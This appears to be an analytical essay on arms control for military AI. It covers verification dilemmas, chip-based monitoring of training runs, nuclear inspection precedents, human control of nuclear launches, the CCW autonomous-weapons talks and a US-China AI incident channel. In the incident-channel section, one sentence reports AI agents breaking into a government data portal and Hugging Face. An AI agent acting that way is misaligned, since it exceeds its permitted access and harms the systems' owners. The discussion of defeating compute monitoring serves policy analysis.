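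Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned than by complying. In some cases no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman show this with a model in which one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. If the monitoring state has only its own spies and satellites, an agreement can hold if

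δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In each period, secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. G is how much better off a successful cheater is than one who is caught. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. As before, δ is the weight a government gives to the next period.

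If δ is 0.95, λ is 0.2, k is 0.2, G is 10 and S is 3, then τ, the share of attempts that are detected, must be at least about 0.5. If spies and satellites would detect only 30 percent, the agreement also needs inspectors. But inspectors improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war, and at some point the inspected state is safer without the agreement.

The formula assumes that everyone finds out as soon as secret arming succeeds. A state that secretly kept its targeting software could hide it until a war began, so an agreement on AI would need a higher chance of detection than the formula gives.

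Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it was not hiding weapons. It believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could watch being built without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor from outside.

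### Distinguishability and integration

This trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the difference to two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a net for clearing debris from orbit could also catch an enemy's satellite. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how far its military and civilian development differ, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When distinguishability is low, states need closer inspections to detect cheating.

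Integration is how widely a technology is used across a state's military and civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread further. Nuclear technology is important but has low integration because it is used for a few purposes in isolated places, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks. An inspector in a drone factory may learn how the country makes many other drones, including ones the agreement doesn't cover.

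The two properties give four combinations. Vaynman and Volpe call the last one in the table the "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspections there but cannot safely allow them.

| Military and civilian use | Integration | Main difficulty | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Little | 2: long-range rockets from 1970, early space technology | Limits on both |
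| Hard to tell apart | Low | Detecting cheating | 6: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, early rockets, early rifles, hypersonic vehicles | Limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Protecting secrets | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Many limits, without inspections or with restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Both | 5: cyber weapons, drones from 2006, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology from 1970 | One treaty, on biological weapons |

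Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every kind of weapon or weapon platform that states have used in the modern era. They identified 24 technologies from existing lists of military technologies and the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They rated each one high or low on both properties. Where a rating changed over time, they split the technology into periods, which gave 29 cases.

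Long-range missiles became easier to limit once the United States could distinguish them from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads, so American intelligence could tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit the missiles.

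By the 1970s, the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to wreck it, and armies and companies had found many uses for satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might make violations detectable but could reveal sensitive information about American military and civilian activities in space.

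The Biological Weapons Convention, the one treaty in the dead zone, fits the theory fairly well, since it has no inspections and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. Early rockets, early rifles and hypersonic vehicles fit less clearly, because states might have been able to limit them but did not. Vaynman and Volpe regard the rifles and hypersonic vehicles as neutral evidence, since governments had other reasons not to want limits.

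The same researchers rated the technologies and interpreted the negotiations, and they already knew how the negotiations had turned out. Five cases are also too few to firmly support a rule about the dead zone. The researchers deliberately set politics aside. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes Vaynman's later argument that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. The theory is therefore more useful for judging how hard an agreement would be to check than for predicting whether governments will make one.

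AI is not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe left out components and other technologies that support weapons but are not weapons. In an online appendix, they quickly rated some of these and gave semiconductors and high-performance computers the dead-zone combination. They warned that counting such cases would exaggerate the support for their theory, since states had little to gain from limiting these technologies anyway.

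Their conclusion about AI is therefore an extrapolation. They expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because a system's purpose is hidden in its code and states will refuse to show code that might expose their other forces. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, although other states can then respond only after the damage is done.

### Planning software, drones and training clusters

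Vaynman and Volpe treat AI as one technology, but an agreement would have to limit something more specific, and compliance is easier to check for some limits than for others.

Planning software is the hardest to check, because armies and companies use much the same programs. To find out what an army uses a program for, inspectors would have to see the data the program works on. No army could accept that, because the data could include its war plans.

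Small autonomous drones are also in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe say they entered it in 2006, when the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence and civilian and military models began to converge. In 1987, states had agreed to restrict exports of some drones, but they reached no new agreements after 2006.

Large armed drones are easier to recognise, since they need extensive support and carry heavy weapons. States could count them as they counted combat aircraft under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which restricted where and when inspectors could look. But counting drones doesn't show whether they choose their own targets, which a software update can change. States could therefore use counts to check a cap on large drones, but not a ban on autonomy.

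A large training cluster of thousands of linked chips looks the same whether it is training a military model or a civilian one. Its distinguishability, as Vaynman and Volpe define the term, is low. But an agreement could limit all large training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then only have to tell a large run from a small one or from other computing, and a large run uses many chips and a lot of electricity.

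Checking limits on training would still put secrets at risk because, as Daley points out, the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. These limits therefore resemble those on warships and aircraft, where states could detect violations but had to protect their secrets. Limits on training also restrict civilian AI, which gives governments and companies more reason to oppose them.

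### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips n that a training run needs is

n = C / (r × t)

where C is the number of operations in the run, r is the number of useful operations a chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21. A run of 10^26 operations then needs about 29,000 chips.

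At the slowest of the three rates considered earlier, better methods would cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. After two years, the same capability would take a ninth of the compute, or about 3,200 chips. At the fastest rate, a sixteenfold cut each year, it would take about 113 chips after two years. The power figures below assume that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking.

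| Task | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model today | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| Train an equally capable model in two years | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| Run a large finished model | 64 | 0.09 megawatts |

A 40-megawatt site is hard to hide from satellites or the power company, but a 4.5-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary data centre. At $40,000 per chip, the $160 million smuggling network mentioned earlier would have moved about 4,000 chips, enough for the later run.

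Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. During training, a developer feeds trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights. A user of the finished model only has to process a question and an answer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and producing a token takes about two per weight. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 10^26 operations to train but only about 2 × 10^12 to produce one token.

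The number of chips needed to use a model therefore depends mostly on how much memory its weights need and how many people use it at once. The 64 chips in the table match the smallest set-up Mozilla suggested for Kimi K3, and they would fit in one room. An army with thousands of users would need many more, but it could spread them among ordinary server rooms. Inspectors are most likely to detect a forbidden model while a state is training it. After that, the state can copy the weights to any base that has a few dozen chips.

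### How inspectors would monitor training

Monitoring would probably begin with an inventory of chips. Few companies make the most advanced ones, so governments could record each chip's serial number at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. Suppose that an operator declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 3,200 of them elsewhere. The chance that an inspector who asks to see n chips at random finds at least one missing is

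1 − 0.968^n

Checking 71 chips gives a 90 percent chance of detection. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, uses similar random checks on nuclear material and aims for about the same chance of detection for the most sensitive types. But random checks cannot reveal chips that nobody recorded, such as smuggled chips or those sold before the inventory began.

States would also declare their large clusters and announce each training run above an agreed size before it started. Even a false declaration can help inspectors, because it gives them specific claims to disprove. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Declarations are less useful if a state leaves out a secret site, or if a developer splits one large run among several companies or countries so that each part stays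 below the agreed size.

Operators of declared clusters would keep logs of what their chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification and includes a way to test such logs by repeating part of the work. The developer saves copies of the model during training. An inspector picks two copies, repeats the training between them on trusted chips, and compares the result with the later copy. This can show that the logged work is genuine, but not that the log is complete. An operator might also disguise training as, for example, weather forecasting, so the paper also discusses how to verify other kinds of computing in AI data centres.

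Chips could also produce evidence themselves through cryptographic attestation. A chip would use a secret key to sign a record of its work, and anyone could check the signature. With suitable methods, the record could prove that a run stayed below the limit without revealing the model or its training data. But a state with skilled engineers might extract the key or alter the chip, and older chips may lack the necessary features.

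Inspectors could guard against altered chips by attaching their own equipment. Network taps would measure the traffic between chips, which is heavy during large training runs, and other sensors would measure electricity use. The state being inspected would worry that the taps also copied secrets.

Finally, inspectors would visit the sites at short notice to check serial numbers, seals and cables. They can only visit places they know about, so they would depend on satellites, spies and whistleblowers to find hidden clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining several methods so that a cheater who defeats one still has to defeat the others, but it also lists unsolved technical problems.

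Compliance checks have to happen quickly. The IAEA schedules inspections according to how soon a state could make a weapon from diverted material, usually every one, three or twelve months. With 87,000 chips instead of 29,000, the training run in the example would take only about 33 days. Daley argues that if monitors discover a forbidden run after the state has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants chips to report during training and inspectors to be able to challenge a suspicious run at once.

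### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

States have more than 50 years of experience inspecting one another's nuclear activities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) groups nuclear agreements by whether they aim to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, or ban nuclear tests. The strongest verification system in each group has had no known major failure.

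Weaker systems did fail. Under its standard agreements, the IAEA could check the nuclear sites that a state declared but had little power to look elsewhere. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities without the agency noticing, but no state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site the agency was checking. After Iraq came close to making a bomb, the IAEA negotiated a supplement to the agreements, the Additional Protocol, that lets inspectors visit almost any location.

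The agency still relies on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. The Additional Protocol has also had little testing. In Iran, inspectors used it to investigate three suspected sites and found uranium particles at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. Baker notes that the public record cannot include any weapons programme that is still secret.

Hidden AI clusters might be harder to find than hidden nuclear plants. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and inspectors can find traces of them by wiping a surface with a cloth. Chips removed from a room leave no such traces behind.

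Baker is cautiously optimistic about monitoring AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed their nuclear weapon bases. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about the same or less.

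But Baker thinks this depends on preparation. Engineers must develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and governments should start with a limited system that they can quickly expand. The strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. Baker doesn't try to show that governments will want an agreement, and the checks he proposes would not detect a finished model on a military computer.

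The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nobody has a comparable test for AI. Researchers are trying to work out how models function internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

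This objection applies less to Baker's proposal than to rules about what a model can do or what an army uses it for, because inspectors can measure chips and electricity even if they cannot judge a model. Most proposed limits on military AI restrict capabilities or uses.

### When better monitoring means better spying

Baker hopes better technology will make inspections less intrusive, but in August 2026 Daley warned that the same technology can make them more revealing. He argues from the imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. National laws would require AI developers, cloud companies and cluster operators to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint technical office would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

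Even if these reports contained no training data or model details, a rival might still learn from a series of them how often a laboratory ran experiments, how reliable its chips were, and how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis. The rival could learn more by using AI tools to combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and data on electricity use. It could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better tools, so the state supplying them cannot know how much it is revealing.

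Daley expects these concerns to reinforce one another. A state that fears spying supplies less information, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement there use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

Daley's historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a scientific finding. One uncertainty was whether a state might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The danger was real, but nobody knew how practical the method was, so opponents of a ban could assume the worst. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground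 tests.

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates proof of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before an agreement, independent experts should test how much other information each method leaks, including when someone combines many reports. They should also test proposed ways of cheating, so that opponents cannot treat every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless.

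Daley wants Chinese and American specialists to start testing equipment before their governments settle on negotiating positions. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, but their work took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI. He also wants governments to agree in advance on penalties that increase with the seriousness of a violation, from extra inspections to the loss of market access.

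Nuclear inspections suggest that Daley's cycle is not inevitable. Baker quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency disclosing confidential information it had collected since 1970. But inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, while inspecting a data centre could reveal more, because companies, spies and soldiers may all use it. Daley says his remedies would slow the cycle but not stop it. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that filtering would work against a determined state.

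### What a limit on training would miss

Daley's agreement would let both countries train models of any size as long as they declared them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, proposed much stricter rules in 2025. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a coalition led by the United States and China whose members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also track AI chips and keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because better methods would let a cheater use fewer chips.

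At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^24 operations would take about 290 chips for 100 days. Sixteen chips would need almost five years, so a cluster small enough to escape the rules could not break the limit quickly. To do so, a cheater would have to link many small clusters or hide a larger one.

MIRI's limit would apply to military and civilian training alike, so it could stop armies from getting more powerful general models. It would do much less to restrict the models they already have. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, almost six times the limit. The agreement would ban training another model on that scale, but existing copies would remain in use.

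Many military models are also too small for the limit to matter. A program that recognises vehicles in drone footage usually takes far less than 10^22 operations to train, and three chips could perform 10^22 operations in 100 days. Inspectors watching large clusters would not see an army train such a program or install it on a thousand drones.

A military server room with 64 chips would be large enough to fall under the rules. If the army declared it, monitors might be able to confirm that the chips were running a model rather than training one. To find out whether the model was planning supplies or choosing targets, they would have to see its work, which would show a possible enemy what the army planned to attack.

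## Limits on use that leave the technology in place

An army can promise to keep people in charge of certain decisions without letting inspectors into its server rooms. It keeps its models, data and staff, and accepts a rule about a particular decision or target, or about what it must tell a rival. Such a limit usually disrupts an army less than withdrawing the technology, because the army does not have to relearn manual methods or plan for slower work. It can also respond at once if a rival cheats, whereas an army that had disbanded its AI units might need a year or more to rebuild them.

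An army that accepts a limit on how it uses AI but keeps the software can quickly break that limit, and outsiders may not be able to tell. Such a limit is therefore most likely to last if breaking it brings little advantage, or if the other side can detect violations.

### Nuclear launch decisions

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state that keeps this promise cannot let a machine order a launch. Neither side agreed to inspections, so each would probably learn of a breach by the other only from a spy, a defector or the launch itself.

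The Biden–Xi statement is narrower than a promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. They said that people would control every action critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision. Early warning informs the decision, so their promise covers systems like the one that mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983, which the Biden–Xi statement does not clearly cover. A president who has a few minutes to respond to an AI's warning still makes the decision, but may have little else to base it on.

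Neither leader gave up anything he is known to have wanted. Human control was already American policy, and heads of government have an obvious reason not to hand their greatest power to software. A state whose submarines would survive a surprise attack also has no need to launch within minutes. If both sides would have kept humans in control anyway, critics can fairly ask what the promise achieves.

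A cheap promise can still matter if each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt. Suppose again that a state gets 5 if both sides keep people in charge, 3 if it alone automates and 1 if both automate. Let S be what it gets if it keeps people in charge while its rival automates. If S is below 1, the state should keep people in charge only if it thinks the probability p that its rival will do the same satisfies

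p ≥ (1 − S) / (3 − S)

A state with secure nuclear forces loses little if its rival automates. Its S may be 1 or more, in which case it should keep people in charge whatever the rival does, and the promise makes no difference. For a state that fears a surprise attack, S might be −1, and it should then keep people in charge only if p is at least 50 percent. A promise that raised its estimate of p from 40 to 60 percent would change its choice, even though nobody gave up anything to make it.

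In 1990, the economist Robert Aumann identified a weakness in this kind of reassurance. A government that secretly meant to automate would make the same promise, because it would get 3 instead of 1 if its rival did not automate. The promise becomes more believable if the government also does something that would be awkward to undo. In December 2024, for example, Congress wrote a policy of human control over nuclear launches into the annual defence law.

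Other countries have asked for more. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it the following month. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised human control, so it probably objected less to the principle than to other countries setting terms for its nuclear command.

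### Human involvement in major operations

Donald Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved when armed forces use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that people must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would stop a drone from choosing a target by itself. But he then said that AI must not act alone in "major military actions", a narrower rule that would change very little because no army is known to have let software start a major operation.

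VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi said that AI must always remain under human control but did not mention armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is therefore unclear whether the two presidents agreed on a rule or only found that they shared an attitude.

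Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Confirming each strike would take more staff, but a large army could provide them. In a campaign that processes 1,000 targets a day, spending ten minutes on each would take about 167 hours, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. Spending an hour on each would take 125 officers. Without information from outside the targeting software, the officers would tend to confirm its mistakes. Delay could be a bigger problem than staffing, since a mobile missile launcher may drive away within the hour. An army could reasonably accept the longer check for buildings and a shorter one for moving targets.

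Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on an AI system's recommendations. He also said that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war, which makes it hard to know where a rule would help most.

### What a treaty on autonomous weapons would forbid

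Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the law of war already applies to these weapons. An army that uses one must still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Governments disagree about what rules to add, and some of their proposals would restrict armies much more than others.

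| Proposal | What it would forbid | What an army would lose |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Lethal weapons that act with no human involvement, strike indiscriminately, change their own behaviour and cannot be stopped | Almost nothing, since hardly any army would want such a weapon |
| United States and several allies, 2023 | Autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as ones designed to attack civilians | Nothing that the law allows now |
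| International Committee of the Red Cross | Unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people | Drones that find and attack soldiers by themselves |
| Total ban | All autonomous weapons | Automatic missile defences too, unless the treaty exempted them |

China can therefore support a treaty in principle without giving up any weapon it is likely to build. The Red Cross proposal is the first in the table that would noticeably change how armies fight. It would forbid some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, for example by limiting how long they may operate and over how large an area, and by keeping them away from civilians.

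Even the Red Cross rule would restrict Ukraine less than it appears to. Many of Ukraine's drones use software only to finish an attack on a target that the pilot chose before losing the signal. Most definitions would not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. Ukraine would lose more if it could not use drones that search for soldiers in jammed areas without a pilot's control.

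Other states would struggle to prove a breach, because victims rarely know whether software chose the target. Investigators may recover a camera and a processor from a drone's wreckage, but a drone with a human pilot can carry both. Drones that keep finding targets under heavy jamming arouse suspicion, though a pilot could be steering them through a fibre-optic cable. The best evidence is in the attacker's own records, and no current proposal would let an enemy read those during a war.

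### Why governments disagree

The United States made its main argument in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, where it said that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians, for instance if a munition deactivates itself when it finds no proper target, or if software warns a commander that civilians are nearby. On this view, a ban might forbid some of the weapons best at avoiding civilians. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not require a person to approve every attack.

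Russia said at the talks in 2022 that existing law did not need adapting to autonomous weapons. It has also argued that such weapons can make fewer mistakes than human operators, and that countries should discuss them only under the CCW, where any member can block a decision. Israel has said that autonomy can help an army obey the law. It argues that people exercise judgement when they design, test and deploy a weapon, so they do not have to exercise it again at the moment of attack.

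The Red Cross says that a person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, when or where. The law expects a commander to judge whether each attack would harm too many civilians. According to Anews, the Red Cross thinks this is difficult if the commander cannot predict the weapon's effects. The UN human rights office says that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people.

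*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, also warns of biased software and of attacks for which nobody is held accountable. Amnesty's Carolyn Horn urged governments to start negotiating "before these systems become entrenched in military practice". Like those who think military AI is irreversible, she worries about entrenchment, but she sees it as a reason to negotiate quickly.

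The American argument is convincing for some weapons, such as a ship's defences against missiles over open sea. It doesn't justify letting an army use a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, since such a weapon can't be relied on to spare civilians. The Red Cross's concern about prediction doesn't justify a total ban either, and the Red Cross doesn't ask for one. Governments could probably agree to forbid unpredictable weapons, at least in general terms. They disagree more about weapons that target soldiers and about whether the rules should be binding.

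### The Geneva compromise

In October 2026 the UN's First Committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. According to the Red Cross, 163 states used it to call for negotiations on an instrument. Two years earlier, 166 states had voted for a milder resolution in the General Assembly. Such resolutions are not binding, but they pass by majority, so no single country can block them.

The CCW's review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November, decides by consensus among 128 member states. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the organisers to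 cancel several formal meetings, and that delegates settled on a compromise only after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

The conference agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. The group can build on the consensus it reached on possible elements before the conference.

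The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026, according to Anews. The Red Cross said it regretted the missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The opponents gave up very little, since each can still block a binding text in 2028.

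Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They have enough votes, and no opponent could stop them. But the United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly not join, and a member that feared an armed neighbour might later withdraw, as Finland did from the landmine treaty. Continuing within the CCW would keep the main military powers in the negotiations, but the resulting text might place no obligations on them.

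### Voluntary commitments

Governments have also made promises that were not meant to become law. In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to test military AI thoroughly, give it clearly defined uses, train its operators and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Almost 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version also included the broad promise of human control over nuclear decisions and the information behind them, but the final version, from November 2023, left this out.

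Also in February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), the first of them in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action. China did not endorse the more detailed text from the 2024 Seoul summit. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

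These texts do not forbid any weapon. A government that skips its tests breaks its promise, but others would find out only if the system failed in public. A careful army would spend the time and money on testing anyway, so the promise matters most inside less careful ones. An officer who wants to delay an untested system can point to the government's commitment to testing. The managers of the V-22 Osprey might have skipped fewer tests under such pressure.

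The falling support for REAIM suggests that informal texts are easier to agree on than treaties only while the leading powers are interested.

### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have made more progress in holding talks on AI. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade talks. On 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold their next exchange by November (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

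The agreement asks both countries to speak up when something goes wrong, but it does not prevent either from building or using anything. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gave the example of AI agents accidentally breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is currently unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government data portal and Hugging Face.

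Violations of this rule would be easier to notice than those of most limits on military AI. A government that finds foreign agents in its power grid knows whether anyone has called to explain them. It could not detect an accident that a rival concealed at home, but one like that would be less likely to start a war.

A government that makes the call also admits a failure, and may reveal what its systems can do or how it detected the problem. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that whether the channel lasts depends on how well both sides protect such information. He adds that each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the threshold to be serious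 physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account, lists similar questions for the November session. The two sides would have to decide which events count as major risks, which they must report and how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

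A 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies suggests that practical rules of this kind can work between rivals. Their ships often manoeuvred dangerously close to one another, so the navies agreed to keep clear, use common signals and stop aiming guns at each other in mock attacks. They kept their ships and weapons, and their officers met every year to discuss complaints. A captain could see whether the other ship was obeying. Software gives fewer visible signals, so an AI channel would rely more on what each government chose to say.

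A line is also useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI dialogue may have a related problem, because economic officials run it. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. They may be the right people to discuss a runaway commercial program, but news of a military accident would have to reach commanders quickly. In September the two governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

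United Daily News reported that the next session would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether the two delegations met that day. Bessent had said he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, suggested that they also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would begin to turn a channel for reporting accidents into a way of preventing them.

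### Whether agreements would bind only the United States

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States would keep any AI agreement with China and that China would not. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. In their view, American companies would obey because the rule of law backs treaties in the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure the rules were not obeyed in China. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also believe China wants limits because it is behind in AI models and chips and would gain if others slowed down while it sped up.

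They think inspectors could not solve this problem, because a model looks the same whether it is used for harmless or hostile purposes. They also think sharing technology under international supervision could make matters worse. Their example is Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American programme to spread civilian nuclear technology, which sometimes supplied equipment and trained staff to countries that went on to build weapons. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, rented computing power and expertise, and think strict controls could preserve the advantage for nearly ten years. A note in the article says that Claude largely wrote this middle part, using ideas from a conversation with one of them.

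Their case is strongest against agreements that cap what each side may build, because a side that secretly violated one could gain a lot. It also has some force against a ban on autonomous weapons. If jamming cut drones off from their pilots in a battle over Taiwan, and American drones waited for approval while Chinese drones did not, American forces could suffer heavy losses because they complied with the ban.

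This argument is much weaker against rules that the United States would follow anyway. Washington keeps people in charge of nuclear launches for its own safety, so a false Chinese promise to do the same would harm it only if it relaxed its defences in response. A telephone line doesn't require either country to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, agrees that the rivalry leaves little room for cooperation, and thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that can be achieved. But VOA reports that he said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

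The historical record is also less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The United States left both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty when it decided they no longer served its interests, and American law did not prevent it. Soviet cheating on biological weapons did the United States little lasting harm, because Washington had other ways to deter an attack.

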